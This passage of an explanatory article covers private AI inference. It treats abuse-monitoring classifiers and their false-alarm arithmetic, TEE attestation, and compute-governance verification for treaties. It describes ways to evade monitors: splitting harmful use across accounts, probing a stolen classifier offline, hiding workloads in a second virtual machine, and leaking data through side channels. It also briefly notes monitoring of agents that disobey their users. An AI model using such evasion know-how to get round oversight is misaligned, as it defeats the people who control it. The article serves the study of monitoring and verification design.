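- 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Harmful conversations are so rare that even a classifier with a very low error rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags. At the rates assumed here, the classifier classifies 99.9 per cent of all conversations correctly, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags is correct. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives such figures when announcing its system.

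If employees could read the flagged conversations at five minutes each, they would need about 840 hours to find the 90 harmful ones. If nobody can read them, the laboratory has to act on the flags alone. If it suspended every flagged account, about 111 innocent conversations would lead to suspension for each harmful one. With a stricter threshold, the classifier might raise only 100 false alarms but catch 50 harmful conversations. Two thirds of the flags would still be wrong, and half of the harmful conversations would be missed.

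Counting flags for each account works better. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 100,000 accounts with 100 each, and five accounts produce all the harmful conversations, 20 each. The laboratory investigates any account with at least three flags. An honest account gets 0.1 false alarms on average, and if these occur independently, only about 15 honest accounts reach three. Each of the five harmful accounts gets about 18 correct flags, so the laboratory would almost certainly find all five.

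Real false alarms, however, are not independent. A hospital's poisons unit asks about toxic doses every day, and if the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of its conversations, the unit will usually get at least three flags per 100 conversations. An attacker could also spread the 100 harmful conversations over 100 new accounts and stay below the limit on each.

Both companies' systems let the customer read the flagged text. In the example, a hospital with 10,000 conversations would get about ten false alarms, which one employee could check in under an hour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide the staff for these checks. The work is worthwhile for an honest hospital that wants to know whether someone has stolen a doctor's password. If the customer is the attacker, it only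 learns from the alert that its conversations were flagged.

OpenAI gave few details on how it would handle false positives when it previewed its system, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*. False positives are a practical problem for blocking too, and Anthropic warns that its cyber classifiers may sometimes stop security work it has approved.

### Does unreadable inference shelter abuse?

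The objection to hiding conversations from the model owner is that investigators lose evidence they need. Anthropic defended its 30-day rule by arguing that analysing each conversation separately and then discarding it is not enough. If the customer stores the text, automated systems can still compare conversations over time, which answers part of this objection. But a malicious customer could delete or alter its records, and neither company explains in its announcement how it would detect this. The service could keep a hash of each conversation, which would expose any change without revealing the text.

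A flag also contains too little information to help the victims. If the laboratory learns only that an account triggered a severe cyberattack alert, it can close the account, but it cannot identify or warn the hospital the attacker was planning to break into.

In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, argues that safety does not require broad access to users' data. Tetali says encryption, TEEs and attestation can support strong checks and give stronger, more auditable guarantees than policy alone. When a laboratory promises to review conversations responsibly, outsiders cannot tell how carefully it does so, or whether employees look at conversations they have no reason to read. With attestation, a hospital could verify before sending a record that the TEE runs a specific checking program and that the program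 outputs only a five-bit flag. The program would also check every conversation, while human reviewers can read only a few.

Unlike a promise, the attested check doesn't depend on how the laboratory's staff behave. But it is only as good as the program, and the hospital may know little about the program's most important part.

A laboratory has good reason to keep its classifier secret, because attackers with a copy could test millions of prompts on their own hardware until one got through, without triggering a single flag. But the hospital can then check only the classifier's hash, not what it flags. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* similarly lists abuse-monitoring systems among the things users still have to trust.

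The laboratory could publish the program around the classifier and keep only the classifier secret. Outsiders could then confirm that no more than five bits leave the TEE per conversation. Over 10,000 conversations, that adds up to 50,000 bits, enough for a classifier designed to leak text to send out roughly 1,000 words. The program should therefore also limit how many flags it sends. An independent auditor could examine the classifier in confidence and sign its hash. The auditor could test it on many examples, but could not rule out that some rare phrase triggers a flag.

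The laboratory has to retrain its classifier often because attackers keep finding ways around it. As with Meta's unpublished models, a transparency log would show that the classifier had changed, but not how. The hospital's software could refuse new versions until an auditor had approved them, but this would delay protection against new attacks. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of such systems. If the classifier runs outside the TEE, the laboratory can change it without affecting the attestation.

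A system built to detect weapons research could later also search for leaked documents or illegal drug use, perhaps because a government demanded it. Attestation would accurately report the new program but would not prevent the change.

The companies' lists of what they look for already vary. *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) promised features to keep data private even from OpenAI's employees, except that people might review the most critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, plans to harm others and massive cyberattacks. In 2026, OpenAI's preview also covered agents that disobey their users, and Anthropic's system looks for stolen login details. The comparison shows that the list depends on what a company considers dangerous at the time, but it doesn't prove that either company widened its definition, because these are different services.

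The laboratory could put a public list of categories into the measured program, so that adding a category would change the measurement. But it could still retrain a secret classifier to flag more kinds of text as "cyber misuse" without changing the list. If the hospital received every alert and kept the text, it would have a better chance of noticing the change, because it could see that the system had begun to flag ordinary patient records. A private user who gets no alerts and keeps no records could not see this.

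## Using private inference to verify how compute is used

Compute governance means regulating AI through the hardware it needs. A government trying to limit dangerous AI wants to know who is using large amounts of computing power, whether for training or inference, and with which model and safeguards. It doesn't need the private data in prompts, such as patient records. Private inference could help, because attestation lets an outsider check which software a machine loaded without seeing the prompts or the weights.

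*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for starting with hardware. Large computations are hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and operations per second are easier to count than ideas or data.

### What a provider can report without reading anything

Cloud companies already record basic data about compute use for billing. Ansari lists chip-hours, accelerator type, how the accelerators are connected, power draw and network traffic. If a customer rents 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, the provider can calculate without opening the customer's files that the customer performed at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

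A company that serves a model over the internet also counts tokens. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all do this for every request. They can include the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning, which gives a better idea of how much computation a short answer required.

It is harder to tell training from inference. The hardware paper by Ansari cites classifiers that used data on power, networks and accelerators to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on customers who disguise their work. A customer could also split a job over several clouds. Training the language model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which could in theory be divided into 58 jobs of 10²². Unless the providers compared records, each would see only small jobs.

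### The rules for cloud customers

In October 2023, the US government issued an executive order intended to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export controls still restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may not need to own a chip if it can rent one elsewhere over the internet. In April 2026, Ansari described restrictions on this remote access only as proposed rules.

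Cloud companies identify their customers for their own reasons. The four companies in *Beyond Training* link each request to an account. Ansari distinguishes this from a full "know your customer" check, which would also establish who owns the customer and how it plans to use the machines.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but it sets no such threshold for inference. That leaves a gap, because a developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more work at inference.

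### Software that reports on itself

Gloria Z sets three tests for a data centre's declaration of its work. The declaration must be accurate, so a machine must have run the declared model. The work must follow the agreed policy, for example by using only approved models. The declaration must also be complete, with nothing important left out.

Suppose the operator of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs claims to run only inference, with a few approved models. The operator could run its serving software in TEEs and have it log the time of each request, the model, the computing resources used, and hashes of the prompt and reply. The software would add a summary to a transparency log at regular intervals. An auditor could check the attestation, as the hospital does, to confirm that the published program wrote the log.

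A plain hash would not protect a short prompt, because the auditor could hash a list of common diagnoses and look for a match. So the program has to hash each prompt together with a secret random number, which it reveals only if someone audits that request.

The program could also enforce rules. It could hash the weights as it loads them and refuse any model not on a signed list. Gloria Z suggests that the program could require every prompt to pass a safety classifier, or the user to prove their age through an outside identity service. Neither the model owner nor the auditor would have to read the conversation.

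A list of approved models is an imprecise rule, however. If the hospital fine-tunes an approved model on its own data, the hash changes and the hospital needs a new approval. An approved model can still be used for forbidden work. It may also become much more capable inside software that gives it tools and memory, so the list would have to cover that software too.

### Weight keys as licences

Key release can also work as a licence. The laboratory's key service could give each TEE permission to use the weights for 24 hours, and the measured program would erase them unless the service renewed that permission. The laboratory, or a regulator that controls the key service, could then shut down one model at one site within a day without stopping other programs on the same machines.

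The program needs a reliable clock for this, such as Meta's signed time source. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists licences for running a specific model as a possible mechanism.

Expiring keys would also let a laboratory host its encrypted weights abroad while keeping the key service at home. The host country would get a local service, which the laboratory could end by refusing to renew the key. The host country could switch the machines off but not copy the model. The laboratory could still read prompts from the country's citizens unless the attested program prevented that as well.

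The laboratory might want proof that the machines are where the host says they are. Ansari describes a method in which servers at known locations send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years, according to one estimate.

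All of this depends on the TEE. The host country holds the machines for years, and if it extracts the weights once, refusing to renew the key won't stop it from using them. A weight key also doesn't restrict models the host already has, such as those anyone can download.

A licence built into the chip would cover every model. In one design that Ansari reviews, about 10,000 small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each block disables part of the chip unless the block regularly receives a signed permission. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or 0.5 per cent. In another proposal, an accelerator would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence ran out. The first design would require new chips, whereas weight keys could work on TEEs that companies already own.

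### The completeness problem

Attestation describes one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second one on the same hardware with a different model and no monitoring. Neither machine can detect the other, so the first machine's attestation can be accurate while the second runs a secret workload.

If the data centre hides 1 per cent of its 10,000 GPUs in this way, it has 100 GPUs for other purposes. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they perform 10¹⁷ operations a second together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty with a strict threshold of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden GPUs would reach it in

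10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days.

| Share of the 10,000 GPUs hidden | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12 days |
| 1% | 116 days |
| 0.3% | 386 days |
| 0.1% | 3.2 years |

These times assume that the GPUs never wait for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, the 116 days would become 290. But a state could hide 1 per cent in each of ten data centres and reach the threshold in 12 days, if it could train one model across all of them. Harack and colleagues assume that such distributed training will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

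An auditor would have to account for about 99.7 per cent of this data centre's capacity to ensure that hidden work over a year stayed below the threshold. The centre can perform 10¹⁹ operations a second, only a tenth of the level at which the revoked American order required a report.

One partial solution is to require attestation from every GPU, not just every service. Each GPU has its own identity key, so an auditor with a register of all the chips could demand regular reports from each one. To hide a workload, the operator would then have to run it on unregistered chips, forge reports, or switch a GPU to it between reports.

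### Verification without mutually trusted chips

A state may not accept a report signed with a key that a rival's chip maker installed. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, therefore proposes a system that does not depend on TEEs. It records the data going in and out of the machines and later repeats some of the work. It would run as follows:

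1. Optical splitters copy all traffic between a group of accelerators and the outside world to a simple device called a network tap.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspected state receives a copy of the same signal, so it can check that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The inspected state keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and records which hashes belong to which requests, files or other jobs.
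4. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The inspected state has to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. At least three separate sets of computers in that room check the data against the hashes and run the computation again. Each state trusts one set, and a third party trusts another.
6. The computers check whether the work broke any rules. If they agree, they release a short verdict to both states.

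Both states have to trust the optical splitters, but not each other's chips. A simple splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Chips are far harder to check. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

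The system is meant to deter a state that wants to cheat in secret. Such a state has to avoid detection every time, while the inspector needs to catch it only once. If a share p of the recorded computations is false, and the inspector repeats n of them chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a data centre cheats on 1 per cent of its computations, an inspector who makes 300 checks has a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. The inspector needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance of detecting cheating on 0.1 per cent. These numbers stay the same whether the data centre runs a million computations or a trillion.

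Recomputation works best if it reproduces the original result exactly. Rounding can change a few tokens even on an honest server (see the section on weights). Cankaya argues that the inspector can avoid this if they know the type of accelerator, the exact weights, the software, how the work was divided among the accelerators, and how many requests the accelerators processed together. Of these, only the last changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact recomputation on Qwen3 4B, a small model, with software not yet optimised for speed.

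The inspected state might try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding, filters and jammers could realistically hold such leaks below about a kilobit per second. At that rate, smuggling out a terabyte of weights would take over 250 years. But a kilobit per second could carry about 59 tokens a second, using the earlier figure of 17 bits per token, so the answers from a small secret inference service could still get out.

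Nobody has built the whole system. Stock exchanges already use commercial network taps, but engineers still have to adapt them to withstand a hostile state. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Training is harder to monitor than inference because it moves much more data between machines.

Harack and colleagues similarly judge that states cannot verify compliance with rules for data-centre computation today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Under one scheme, states would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a mutually verified data centre for privacy-preserving computations.

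A shared data centre would mean fewer sites to guard than a sealed room in every facility, but the inspected state would have to send sensitive data to it, even if only in encrypted form. Cankaya considers keeping the data on site safer for the state's secrets, although every extra room is another place where something could leak.

Cankaya's system hides prompts and weights from the inspecting state, whereas private inference hides them from the compute provider. The system requires the inspected state to be able to supply the plaintext. If the hospital encrypts its record for a TEE, the tap records only ciphertext that the compute provider cannot decrypt. The TEE would have to take part in the audit or keep its session keys for later, and stored keys could be stolen.

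### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof is data that lets someone check that a calculation is correct without seeing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash. It can then prove that the committed model produced a certain reply, and the inspector learns neither the weights nor the prompt. These proofs would make the sealed room and its computers unnecessary. The machine that makes the proof still needs the unencrypted weights and prompt, so the method doesn't hide them from whoever runs that machine.

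Generating the proof can take over 2,000 times as long as the computation itself. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself needs about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which the same GPU can do in roughly a third of a second.

Random sampling makes this more practical. One GPU can make about 108 such proofs a day. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day, and calculates how much cheating could be ruled out if no proof failed for a day.

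| GPUs making proofs, 13-billion-parameter model | GPUs making proofs, model 100 times larger (projected) | Proofs per day | Share of false reports ruled out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 110 | above 2.7% |
| 10 | 100 | 1,100 | above 0.28% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 11,000 | above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 108,000 | above 0.0028% |

For the smaller model, 100 GPUs are 0.05 per cent of the fleet. The projection for the larger model assumes that the overhead grows with the square root of the model's size, as it did in tests of models up to 13 billion parameters. The projection could be wrong for a model 100 times larger.

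The proofs also use whole numbers, while accelerators use rounded decimals, so a proof may describe a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the reply. Reproducing the accelerator's rounding inside a proof is an unsolved problem. Most systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a laboratory may want to keep secret.

Even a perfect proof covers only the request it describes. It doesn't solve the completeness problem, because it can't show that the provider did nothing else with its GPUs.

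### Looking for undeclared work

Recomputing declared jobs has the same limitation if the inspector picks them from the operator's own list, since sampling that list can't find undeclared jobs. Cankaya's taps help because they record all the traffic, including traffic from undeclared jobs. Other measurements could reveal hidden work that sends little data.

**Power.** AI accelerators use a lot of electricity, which a utility or an inspector can meter. But if each GPU and its share of the equipment draws about a kilowatt, the 100 hidden GPUs use 100 kilowatts out of a total of 10 megawatts. An inspector would need a meter accurate to better than 1 per cent to detect them. The operator could also claim that those GPUs were doing approved work, which would account for the power they used.

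Recomputation can expose such a claim by showing how much work the declared jobs need. If they need only 9,900 GPUs and the power meter suggests that 10,000 were busy, the inspector has found a discrepancy. But GPUs often wait for data or for each other, and the inspector would have to predict this waste to within 1 per cent. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring falsely detects AI training.

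Training and inference produce different patterns of network traffic between machines, because GPUs that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates. An operator can make this difference less clear by having the GPUs exchange updates less often. In the distributed training run INTELLECT-1, the machines did so only once every 38 minutes.

The inspector can fill a machine's memory with random data, then request the contents of random locations and time the replies. Reading local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while reading another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds and reading even a very fast disk takes several. If the operator has kept 10 per cent of the memory free for a hidden model, each request has a 10 per cent chance of landing on data that isn't in memory. Fifty requests would expose the operator 99.5 per cent of the time.

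The machine cannot do normal work during this test. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Gloria Z suggests a less disruptive version where the inspector requests a quick calculation with part of the approved model's weights. A GPU that had replaced those weights with another model's would return the result too late.

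Researchers have tested some of these parts separately. The engineering company Amodo Design has run early experiments on wiping memory, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector that used power, temperature and other readings to distinguish training from inference and estimate a model's size. According to Gloria Z, tests of TEE-based verification have used a small model inside a CPU's TEE, not a frontier model on many GPUs.

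The table compares the proposals on the three tests, assuming that their hardware works as intended.

| Proposal | Accurate? | Follows the policy? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's billing records | If the provider is honest | Shows the amount of use, but not the model's behaviour | Only for that provider's customers |
| Attested usage log | Yes | Yes, for rules written into the program | No, a second virtual machine can escape it |
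| TEE that runs only approved models | Yes, for the model's identity | Yes, for the list of models | No |
| Expiring weight keys | Shows where the key service released the weights | Can stop a model after a violation | Only for models the host cannot get elsewhere |
| Captured traffic and recomputation | Yes, with a known chance of error | Yes, if the checking software recognises the violation | For traffic through the taps |
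| Zero-knowledge proofs | Yes, for the sampled requests | Only for rules that the proof can express | No |
| Power and memory checks | Roughly | No | Partly |

### States that own the machines

Confidential computing is designed to protect against a dishonest operator who might cut corners to make money, but treaty verification has to work against a government that owns the data centre, can order its companies to cooperate, and can open any server. The physical attacks described earlier are therefore a central problem for verification.

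Ansari replies that a treaty can rely on breakable hardware as long as the hardware shows signs of tampering, just as international nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records. A state could open up individual chips in a laboratory, but Ansari considers it implausible that it would do this to thousands.

The recent memory-bus attacks weaken this argument, because they extract a CPU's keys cheaply and without opening a chip. The 100 hidden GPUs would fit in 13 eight-GPU servers, and the state could remove its equipment from them afterwards. Inspectors would need cameras, guards or seals to show that nobody had opened the servers. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, even for a system that does not use TEEs.

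Inspectors also need a way to tell cheating from accidents. A broken cable could cause a hash check to fail. Treating every fault as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but ignoring faults would let the inspected state pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya says the two states must agree in advance on how to investigate faults, but leaves the details open.

### Who controls the controls

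AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, and Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chip makers from one country. More chip makers and open designs would reduce the problem. Cankaya's system avoids it by letting each state use its own computers to check the results.

Whoever issues licences that can switch off a chip or a model could disable another country's hospitals during a trade dispute. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants with their governments' consent but cannot turn them off. Some researchers would require several governments to approve switching off a chip or a model, though Ansari found no detailed design for this.

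An oppressive government could use the same tools to control ordinary users. It could use a register of chips to find and shut down its critics' computers, or approve only obedient models. Large AI companies might support strict licensing because it keeps out smaller competitors. Gloria Z argues that checking how software handles data is still much less intrusive than reading people's chats. She also argues that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government is not using AI for surveillance, though they could do so only if the government let them.

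### The cloud company as overseer

Under some proposals, cloud companies would help enforce AI rules by keeping records, checking customers' claims and cutting off customers who break the rules. Encryption makes this harder, because a company that cannot read the memory a customer is using cannot see which model is running or what it is for.

With encryption, the cloud company can still see much of the information these proposals require, including the customer's identity, the number of GPUs, the hours of use and the power draw. Encryption affects automatic classification of workloads more, because some classifiers that recognise training use readings from inside the accelerator, and NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off its performance counters. The cloud company would have to rely more on power and network data.

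Attested software could restore some of the missing information. A cloud company could offer confidential GPUs only to customers whose program reports the type of work and the model's hash. The company would then know more about these customers than about ordinary ones, whose descriptions of their work it usually can't check. But a customer who wanted to avoid this reporting could go to a provider with looser rules or buy its own machines.

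### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and another 20 for inference in September. Both papers use the same four labels, from "currently deployable" to "speculative".

| Mechanism | Hardware paper, April | Inference paper, September |
|---|---|---|
| Usage records | Currently deployable | Currently deployable |
| Customer identification | Near-term, for full checks | Currently deployable, for account identity |
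| Attestation by TEEs | Requires research and development | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Speculative for single requests |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Not rated separately | Requires research and development |
| Off-switches in chips | Requires research and development | Not rated |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Not rated |

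Newer hardware has made both ratings for TEEs out of date. The April paper's main objection is that confidential computing works on only one GPU at a time, but eight Blackwell GPUs can now share one confidential virtual machine. "Near-term" would be a better rating for inference that fits on such a server. The old ratings still suit training on thousands of accelerators and any use that must withstand attack by a hostile state.

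The September paper calls a mechanism deployable if a major provider uses the underlying technology in production. It based its rating for TEEs on May 2026 documents from four companies, none of which offered attested inference through its ordinary interface. But Apple and WhatsApp were already running attested inference services for the public, so TEEs are deployable by the paper's definition. OpenAI has since begun testing such a service.

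These corrections don't affect the September paper's bleakest finding, which concerns a state that runs the inference service itself. Ansari rated 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against such a state. The other three, including attestation by TEEs, were only partly effective. (The ratings are one author's judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five.)

Chips that count their own operations might do better, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use, according to an estimate Ansari cites. If work started now, they would be in wide use between 2032 and 2034. The plan also requires that a handful of companies still make nearly all advanced chips by then, and China is investing heavily to end its reliance on them.
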